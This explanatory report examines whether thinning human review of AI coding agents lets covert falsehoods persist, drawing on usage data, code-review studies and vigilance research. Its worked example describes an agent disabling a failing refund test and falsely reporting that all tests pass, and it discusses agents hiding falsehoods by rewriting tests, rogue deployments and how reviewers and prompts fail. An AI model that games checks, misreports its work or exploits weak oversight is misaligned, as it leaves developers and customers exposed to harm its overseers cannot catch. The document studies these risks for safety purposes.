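# Thinning human review of AI agents, and whether it raises the risk from deception

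## What does it mean for human review of AI agents to thin out?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many steps itself, such as running commands or editing files. People usually keep some control over agents through human review, in which someone approves an agent's actions beforehand, watches it work, or checks the results. Review thins out when people check a smaller share of what agents do, or when the remaining checks catch less. Some researchers worry that false accounts of finished work then go unnoticed for longer. It is an open question how far this worry is justified, and whether thinner review matters more than agents becoming better at deceiving.

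Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace the payment library in an online shop. The shop's code has 212 automated tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. After the agent swaps the library, the code fails one test, which checks that no customer can receive the same refund twice. The agent marks that test to be skipped, reruns the suite and gets "211 passed, 1 skipped". As its sixtieth action, it reports to the developer that all tests pass. Over the next forty actions, it rewrites the refund page, deletes the old library, updates the documentation and prepares a release. Each of these steps would be sensible if the report were true.

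Each command, edit or message in this story is an action, meaning one step that changes or reads something outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that produces these actions, in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The message about the tests goes into that loop too, so the agent plans its sixty-first action from a record that includes its own claim that everything passed.

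A check is an occasion when a person examines an agent's action, plan, report or record and could object. The developer made two checks, first when she approved the plan at the start and again when she read the message about the tests, which gave her no reason to object.

### Covert falsehoods and honest errors

That message is a covert falsehood, meaning a false or misleading account of its work that an agent gives despite having information that shows otherwise, and that nobody can detect without checking. If an earlier programmer had instead configured the test runner to skip the refund test and print only "OK", the agent might run the suite, see "OK" and report that all tests pass. That report would be an honest error, meaning a false account that an agent gives without having information that contradicts it.

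Neither definition mentions intent, though much of the research on deception does. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and *AI Deception* (2025) separates deception from hallucination (a model confidently making something up) by whether the behaviour is strategic. Intent is reasonable to care about, but it is very hard to infer from a log. The covert falsehood is closer to the test that *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies to records of coding sessions, which asks whether a user who read only the agent's prose would form a wrong picture when the right one was available in the agent's own tool outputs, logs or reasoning.

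A drawback of leaving out intent is that carelessness and lying are grouped together. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent reported that the login setup for npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, was missing. The agent had already inspected source code in which the setup appeared just before the installation command. The report counts as a covert falsehood, though few people would call it a lie, since it is hard to see what it could have achieved.

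The skipped test and the badly configured test runner both appear on the developer's screen as "all tests pass". To tell them apart, she would have to open and read the test output, and even that isn't always enough. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns people who label model answers that a contradiction alone isn't enough evidence of deception, because a typo, a mixed-up label or a formatting error can produce one. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions agents that make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and adds that it is hard to tell whether the AI believes these excuses.

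Careful judges would disagree about some cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* discusses a session in which an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login it could not pass. The agent did have real grounds for the claim, because it had written the link itself and the deployment had succeeded.

Whether the false line was an honest error or a covert falsehood makes no difference to the forty later actions in the shop, which rest on it either way. But it affects what the developer does afterwards. She would repair the test runner after an honest error, while a covert falsehood would also give her a reason to reread everything else the agent has told her.

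### Before, during and after

People can check an agent at three points. The earliest is before it acts, usually through a permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve or refuse its next action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, shows these prompts by default before it runs commands or modifies files. In the shop, a prompt would have shown the developer the one-line edit that switches off the refund test before the agent made it, when the developer could simply have refused. But these prompts cover only commands and edits, so an agent can write a false summary without asking for approval.

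Someone can also watch the agent during the run. The words "1 skipped" would then have appeared on the developer's screen, perhaps for a second. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a watcher has to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it selects and what it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules and the content it produces, all of which arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

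An audit afterwards has the best evidence, because the full change and the complete log are available and nothing is still changing, but it may come too late to prevent harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) treats a failure as undetected if nobody notices it before it affects later actions or people, and separately classifies failures that are visible when there is no longer a meaningful chance to stop them. An audit of the shop's release could reveal the skipped test after customers had already collected double refunds.

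Real arrangements mix these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments and universities, lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring, AI-assisted oversight and batch review, in which a person reviews a group of actions at once. An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that examines an agent's actions in place of a person, so its review is not a human check, however useful it may be.

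It also matters what triggers a check. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sets out designs in which the specification can fix a checkpoint in advance, the agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, or the coordinating software can call in a person because of unusual behaviour or rising cost. Checks that happen only when the agent asks for help are probably a poor defence against covert falsehoods, because an agent that has just reported success has no reason to ask.

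### Fewer checks, and weaker ones

Review density is the number of human checks per hundred agent actions. The developer made two checks in a hundred actions, so the density was 2. The detection rate is the chance that one check catches a falsehood or harmful action when there is one to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) links the capacity of human oversight to the reviewer's workload and the available evidence. In the shop example, the developer had almost no chance of discovering the skipped test by reading the agent's message, because the message contained no evidence of it.

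The number of checks alone can be very misleading. Suppose one developer answers fifty permission prompts per hundred actions and would spot a given problem one time in fifty, while a colleague does two careful readings per hundred actions and would spot it half the time. The first developer makes twenty-five times as many checks. But if we assume for simplicity that the problem is visible in every check, multiplying the number of checks by the detection rate gives one expected catch per hundred actions for both developers.

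Density also affects the detection rate. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This happens through habituation, the weakening of attention to a request after many similar harmless ones. *Agent-Native Applications* likewise warns that approval requests degrade the quality of review when they are too frequent or come under time pressure. So a company that adds prompts may raise the density but lower the detection rate, and the net effect could go either way. Automation bias is a separate weakness, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It doesn't require repetition. A developer can show it on her first day by trusting an agent's claim that "all tests pass" over the "1 skipped" on her own screen.

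A fall in review density need not be a loss. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that people cannot approve every action once chains of actions grow long, and recommends relaxing approvals for agents that have demonstrated reliability. A reviewer who no longer answers fifty prompts may have time to read the whole change. Lower density is worrying when the detection rate does not rise enough to make up for it.

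Thinner review lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of actions, or the time, between a falsehood or harmful action and its discovery. If the agent takes forty more actions before the developer opens the test output and finds the falsehood, the delay is forty actions. The average delay is roughly inversely proportional to review density times detection rate.

### The claim in six steps

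The argument that thinner review raises the risk goes like this:

1. Agents carry out longer chains of actions on a single task than they used to.
2. People do not add checks at the same pace, so review density falls.
3. The people who do check trust the agent too readily, through automation bias and habituation, so the detection rate is low.
4. A covert falsehood therefore lasts through more actions before anyone finds it.
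5. Later work builds on the falsehood while it lasts, so the damage and the cost of repair grow.
6. The risk from covert falsehoods therefore grows, even if agents become no better at deceiving.

When people check an agent's work less often and with more trust, falsehoods almost inevitably last longer unless something else exposes them first, as often happens. If no developer finds the refund bug, for example, a customer will. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual in this respect, because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, only a qualified practitioner can verify the work. In long-range planning, there is no ground truth to measure a plan against, and early errors compound over every later step.

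Much of the harm from a falsehood depends on whether later work builds on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which an agent retains and reuses a state that has gone wrong, from cascade, in which one error influences several later events. The false test report starts as contamination of the agent's own record and becomes a cascade once the refund page, the documentation and the release all rely on it. If the agent had spent those forty actions translating the shop's product descriptions instead, the falsehood could have lasted just as long and done almost no harm.

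Saying that people trust agents' reports "too readily" also makes an implicit judgement. If the reports are becoming more truthful, people should trust them more, and the drop in falsehoods might outweigh the harm from each one persisting longer. The argument that thinner review raises the risk from deception therefore holds only if the number of falsehoods doesn't fall too fast.

The six steps, if they hold, show that thinner review adds to the risk from deception. People sometimes draw a bolder conclusion from them, that the density of review drives the growth of risk more than skill at deceiving does. The steps don't support this conclusion because they don't compare the two effects.

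### What else could make the risk grow

The main rival explanation is that agents are getting better at concealment. Concealment skill is how well an agent can make a covert falsehood survive a careful check. The agent in the shop has hardly any, since it left "1 skipped" in plain view. A more skilful one would rewrite the refund test so that it passes whatever the code does. The output would read "212 passed", and a developer who opened the test would find nothing odd. If agents are becoming more skilful in this way, more checks of the same kind would help little. Redwood Research makes the milder claim that AIs seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers one way to grade concealment. It rates each incident by the level of oversight needed to catch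 or stop it, and the top of the scale is resistance to an active human investigation.

Agents may also have become more inclined to cheat, in which case a hundred actions would contain more falsehoods, each as clumsy as before. Or operators may have given agents wider permissions. A skipped test does little harm in a draft that a colleague still has to release, but it can do a great deal when the agent can release code and issue refunds on its own.

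METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence about agents inside AI companies into means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Concealment skill belongs roughly under means and the inclination to cheat under motive. Thin review and wide permissions are easy to confuse because both belong under opportunity, but the remedy for thin review is more or better checks, while the remedy for wide permissions is less access.

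| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Thinner review | The same model's falsehoods last longer where people check less, and a careful reader of the old logs finds them quickly. |
| Better concealment | A careful check of fixed thoroughness catches a smaller share of the falsehoods from each newer model. |
| Greater inclination to cheat | When people go through every action on the same tasks, newer models turn out to give more covert falsehoods per hundred actions. |
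| Wider permissions | Falsehoods are as frequent and last as long as before, but the harm from each grows with what the agent can reach. |

A rising yearly count of incidents would fit all four rows. A newer model may well come with longer tasks, broader access and fewer prompts, so useful comparisons hold some of these fixed. Even then, the causes may be hard to separate fully. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train models on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads fluently, and training then rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim. If that loop operates, thin review is one cause of better concealment.

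## How much of what agents do is still checked by a person?

Nobody has measured how much of AI agents' work people check overall. The best evidence comes from software development, where people approve fewer actions individually than they did a year ago and comment on a smaller share of the finished code. It is less clear how much of this decline comes from people checking less and how much from people checking at different points.

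### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, but almost all of these were programming. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, covers thousands of customers, but there the researchers could only study tool calls (roughly, actions) one at a time. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records themselves, so they had Claude classify the records and compared its judgements with internal data where they could.

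Anthropic measured Claude Code by the turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable, so the growth came from a small number of extreme uses. The 99.9th percentile has since fallen slightly. Anthropic guesses that new users changed the mix, as the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

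Turn length is a rough guide to how much people review, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and a user may watch a forty-minute turn from beginning to end. But turn length rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed along with better models. The company also thinks its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, so the longest turns may well get longer.

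Experienced users waive approvals more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, with no permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. At 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to waive prompts from the start, so the comparison doesn't show whether people's habits change with experience.

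Experienced users also interrupt more. People with around ten sessions broke in during 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

These two trends are compatible because a developer can stop a bad edit either by refusing it at the prompt, before it happens, or by interrupting the agent while it works. With prompts turned off, only interrupting is left, so someone who moves from approving actions to watching the agent will auto-approve more and interrupt more.

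Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, which seems fair, since watching is a different kind of review. But interruptions record only objections, so a developer who watches closely and sees nothing wrong produces none, just like one who isn't watching. Users interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering. Both interruption rates are low in any case. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave over 90% of the agent's work uninterrupted.

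Interrupting an agent is a particularly weak substitute for human review in catching covert falsehoods, because the agent usually gives its summary at the end of a turn, after the work is done.

Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, from an average of 5.4 times per internal session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so I would expect some fall even if they had kept watching just as closely.

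### Prompts that people approve, or never see

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had reported a rate of 93% in March, but it may have measured the rate differently then. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that review is careless, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To tell careful review from approving by reflex, someone has to include a bad request. When Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, most of them approved it.

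Many users have turned off at least some of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. About 43% of users had a rule that looks narrow but lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, and so in practice do almost anything. Another 5% allowed every shell command. The share of users with their own rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

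These figures can't be combined into a single rate, because some count users, others count sessions, and the groups overlap. Anthropic published them to justify a change to its product, and outsiders can't check them. Still, the only apparent reason for the company to exaggerate how little attention people paid to its own safeguard would be to make the replacement look better.

The replacement is auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirmed the change that day on the news site 9to5Mac. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though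 Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default too. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode beyond coding, making it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week.

People who keep the default almost entirely stop approving routine actions themselves. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer stops far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so this doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe. But people do check a smaller share of what agents do, and the automated reviewer, like the approval prompts it replaces, checks the agent's actions but not what the agent says about them.

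### What happens to the finished code

A developer who ignores approval prompts may still read the result. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague can review before it joins the shared code. One pull request may contain the results of hundreds of agent actions, so a colleague can check them in a single careful review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice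 as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, because output more than tripled and they still reviewed 68% of it. But if the 89% reviewed share holds for early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The extra reviews were mostly approvals without a comment, which roughly doubled, while the median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout.

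He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The volume of pull requests, rather than less careful review of AI-written ones, seems to have caused the decline in human review.

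The usual signs of code quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier work declined slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against covert falsehoods, because somebody has to notice a problem before they can undo it. He and colleagues warn that these measures also miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They regard the company, which set no limits on AI spending, as a near-best case for productivity rather than a typical one.

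In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in both periods. The rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Review fell most for "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% in the later period, or around 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout.

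By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted work and 46% for other work. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a hint that reviewers were paying less attention. It is only weak evidence of that, since cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

Human review looks rarer still when an agent writes the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, but 57.6% of those were reviewed only by other agents, which leaves about 30% of the total with any recorded review by a person. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can read code without leaving a record. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, which may involve little inspection.

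However, some evidence suggests that review of agents' work is increasing. Among repositories with agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Reviewers also seem to put more work into AI-generated code than into human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code.

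Projects appear to decide which changes to leave unreviewed by how risky they look. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* puts the unreviewed share of agents' pull requests at 25% for bug fixes and 69% for tests, among projects that merge some work unreviewed. But a change to a test can also be risky, as with the edit that disabled the refund test in the online shop.

### Inside the AI companies

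AI companies use their most capable agents internally before anyone else can, so thin review would matter more there than in most places. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

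METR thought that some agent activity could escape notice, but the executive summary of its assessment contains no figure for how much went unreviewed. The terms of the assessment also limited what the public could learn, because companies could redact non-public information and could withdraw silently before approving its release.

Other evidence from these companies is mostly testimony, some of which Bodkin and colleagues collect. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only when something stands out. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Under the definition Anthropic used, a person still supervises and approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person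 doesn't have to understand it.

### Outside software

Anthropic's API data come closest to giving a broad picture. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests it is lower for complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and perhaps because these tasks come from more experienced users.

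All of these percentages are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes reported one where there was none. However, the percentages also leave out any review a customer does later, out of Anthropic's sight. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points.

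Independent figures for law, medicine or finance are very scarce. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people, but agents have changed a great deal since then. Vendors' surveys are more common but provide much weaker evidence. For example, in Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 42% of organisations say they trust agents to lead development work with human oversight. Anthropic sells agents, and the figure measures self-reported trust rather than how often people check the agents' work.

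### From turns to checks per hundred actions

To see what such figures could mean for review density, suppose that a developer's agent takes four actions a minute and that three in five trigger a manual prompt. These prompts cover commands, edits and most network access, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Assume also that the developer reads only the agent's message at the end of each turn. The pace and the proportions are guesses.

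At one action every 15 seconds, a 45-second turn contains 3 actions and a 45-minute turn contains 180. If a person sends one message per turn, and each message counts as a check, there are 33 checks per hundred actions in the short turn and 0.6 in the long one. Manual prompts add 60 checks per hundred actions in both cases, or 30 if an allow-rule covers half of the prompts.

| Checks per hundred actions | 45-second turns | 45-minute turn |
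|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | 93 | 61 |
| Allow-rule covers half the prompts | 63 | 31 |
| No prompts to the user | 33 | 0.6 |

While prompts are on, the length of a turn has a modest effect on the density of review. Once they are off, the density depends only on turn length, because it equals 100 divided by the number of actions in the turn. A stable median is therefore only partly reassuring, since most turns may be reviewed as closely as ever while a few very long ones, which contain far more actions each, get almost no review.

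The table overstates how much checking the prompts provide, because it counts every click as a check. If the developer reads only one prompt in ten, the long turn with manual prompts has about 6.6 proper checks per hundred actions instead of 61, so turning prompts off removes only about six. She then relies on reading the agent's own summary, which is exactly where a covert falsehood would be. If a colleague also reviews the pull request, the density rises only from 0.6 to 1.1 checks per hundred actions, but the colleague's review is worth far more than her reading of the summary because the colleague can see the code.

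### What nobody has measured

The developer's attention in this example is an assumption, because no published data show how often people read the prompts they approve in ordinary work or compare an agent's closing summary with its log. The missing data on summaries matter more for covert falsehoods. Anthropic can count approvals and interruptions, but those counts don't show whether a user who was told "all tests pass" opened the test output.

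Most public figures for Claude Code also predate the August 2026 change of default. Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't calculate how many actions an agent takes between human checks. Bodkin and colleagues found no frontier AI company that publishes measures of how well its staff understand what agents produce. They describe a proposal for companies to trace defects back through their review process and record how long each took to discover.

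## Why do people who check agents miss more as they go on?

People who supervise automated systems often miss more problems as time passes, and psychologists explained this in several ways long before AI agents existed. People lose attention during a long watch, search less carefully for things they seldom find, check less for themselves when they have a reliable aid, and lose the skill to judge a job once they stop doing it. Some of these effects now show up in people who check agents. The clearest evidence is about permission prompts. In a large experiment, most people approved an obviously dangerous command. When people review finished code, it is harder to tell carelessness from justified trust.

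### Long watches and rare problems

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the researcher Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his 1948 clock test, as Noyes describes it, military personnel watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*.

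Tired people may miss more signals either because they become worse at telling them from the background or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists call the ability to tell a signal from the background sensitivity, and the amount of evidence a person wants the criterion. In vigilance experiments, false alarms tend to decline along with correct detections, which suggests that the change is often in the criterion rather than in sensitivity. People may simply have learned how rarely signals appear. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly when signals are hard to make out, events come fast or the task strains memory.

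Answering permission prompts is quite like the clock test, since very few of the many similar events a person sees matter. People also detect fewer signals when the background events arrive faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, so a faster agent could be harder to supervise. Reading a pull request is different because the reader sets the pace and has to work out what the code does. In some experiments with complex displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. In others, complexity made the decline worse. Vigilance research is therefore a better guide to prompts and live monitoring than to code review.

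People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Almost all airport bag scans and mammograms show nothing dangerous, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) imitated this kind of screening in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Their participants looked for tools among overlapping photographs and were surprisingly bad at finding them when they seldom appeared. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a later study of a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

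The usual explanation, which Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises, is that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target and give up sooner when they don't find one. Demanding more evidence can be sensible. Suppose that a fraction p of an agent's commands is dangerous, and let L be how many times likelier a command's appearance would be if it were dangerous than if it were harmless. Under signal detection theory, the reviewer should refuse the command when

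L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrongful refusal)/(cost of a miss)

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and a miss and a wrongful refusal do equal harm, L has to exceed 999 to justify a refusal. If a miss does 500 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, L only has to exceed about 2. A reviewer who adjusts for how rare dangerous commands are, but not for how much harm a miss would do, will approve far too many of them.

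Some of these misses come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people responded faster when targets were rare, and that they often caught their mistakes if they could correct their last answer. A developer who approves a command usually can't, because the agent runs it immediately.

Rarity also makes improvements in agents' reliability less reassuring. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error." Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 reports from an agent are false and that reviewers catch 92% of them, so that 0.8 get through. If a better agent gives only one false report in 1,000 and reviewers catch 27%, 0.73 get through, which is hardly an improvement. These percentages come from a game,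 and people checking code may behave quite differently, but reviewers probably still catch a smaller share of false reports when there are fewer to find.

### Relying on the aid and losing practice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic demonstration of automation bias in 1999. They tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator, as Aviation Today (2000) reported. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the others had only their instruments. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were always right, and warned those with the aid that it could fail. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events 3% of the time. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, the students followed the aid about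 65% of the time.

The aid still improved average performance. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment with matching figures, in which the aid overlooked six events in a hundred and gave false directions on another six. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the hundred events on average, compared with about 84 for those without it. The higher average hid the fact that students with the aid were much worse at noticing the events it overlooked.

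The students underrated the aid. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. So a developer could believe that her agent is often wrong and still not open the test output when the agent reports that all tests pass.

Automation bias is surprisingly hard to reduce. In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member to some sessions, told some students that they had to verify every recommendation, and displayed the word "Verify" beside recommendations for half of them. None of these changes measurably reduced either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to students in advance reduced the number of false recommendations they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

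Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire, and the same pilots said afterwards that a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to remember seeing expected signs that had not been there. If reviewers of agents misremember in the same way, their later accounts of what they checked will make their reviews look more thorough than they were.

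Since automation bias doesn't depend on repetition, it explains a low detection rate better than a falling one. Loss of skill takes much longer to develop. Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation in industrial control leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of the process, but an operator who only monitors gets little practice at either. In a comparison the paper cites, experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may perform more like a beginner.

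Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how quickly a supervisor's skill declines. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on it, points out that Bainbridge assumed people had once done every automated task themselves, but many of today's systems were automated from the start. A programmer who has always worked with agents may never acquire the skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

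### A dangerous command in plain sight

The most direct evidence about people who check agents comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up by Anthropic. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

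Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Nobody had disguised the commands. The evidence was in the text the testers were approving, so an agent could have gotten a harmful action past 910 of the 1,053 testers without any skill at concealment. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that weak review can let harm through even if agents get no better at deception.

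If detection falls from 17% to 5% while review density stays the same, detection takes about 3.4 times as long on average. But habituation explains only part of the failure, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have trusted the agent, expected every prompt to be routine, or paid little attention to prompts from the start. Shorter sessions alone would therefore not solve most of the problem.

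The decline itself is also less certain than it appears. Each tester saw one altered prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when to alter a prompt. If the vendor went by time rather than by number of prompts, for example, testers who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the altered one, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

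The setting probably lowered the detection rate as well. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so a careless approval wouldn't hurt them. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, although the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. A developer working on her own company's database might look more carefully than a paid tester. But she might also be more absorbed in her work, or have clicked "approve" many thousands of times rather than fifty, and either could make her less careful.

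Anthropic had a commercial interest in human reviewers doing poorly, as it did with its figures on approvals. An independent replication in which people worked on their own code would be very useful. But the result would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for manual approval to look like a reliable safeguard.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. But it does suggest that users still exercise some judgement.

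The experiment also tested harmful actions rather than covert falsehoods. The prompt contained everything needed to spot the danger, whereas the developer in the online shop couldn't have learned about the skipped test from the agent's message. With the same attention, people would presumably catch even fewer false reports than dangerous commands.

### Reviewers of agents' code approve more over time

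Code review gives people more time and evidence than a permission prompt does. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in public software projects. The reviews came from 400 people who had each done at least ten, over about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues grouped the reviews into ten levels of reviewer experience with agents' work.

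| Per review | Least experience | Most experience |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |

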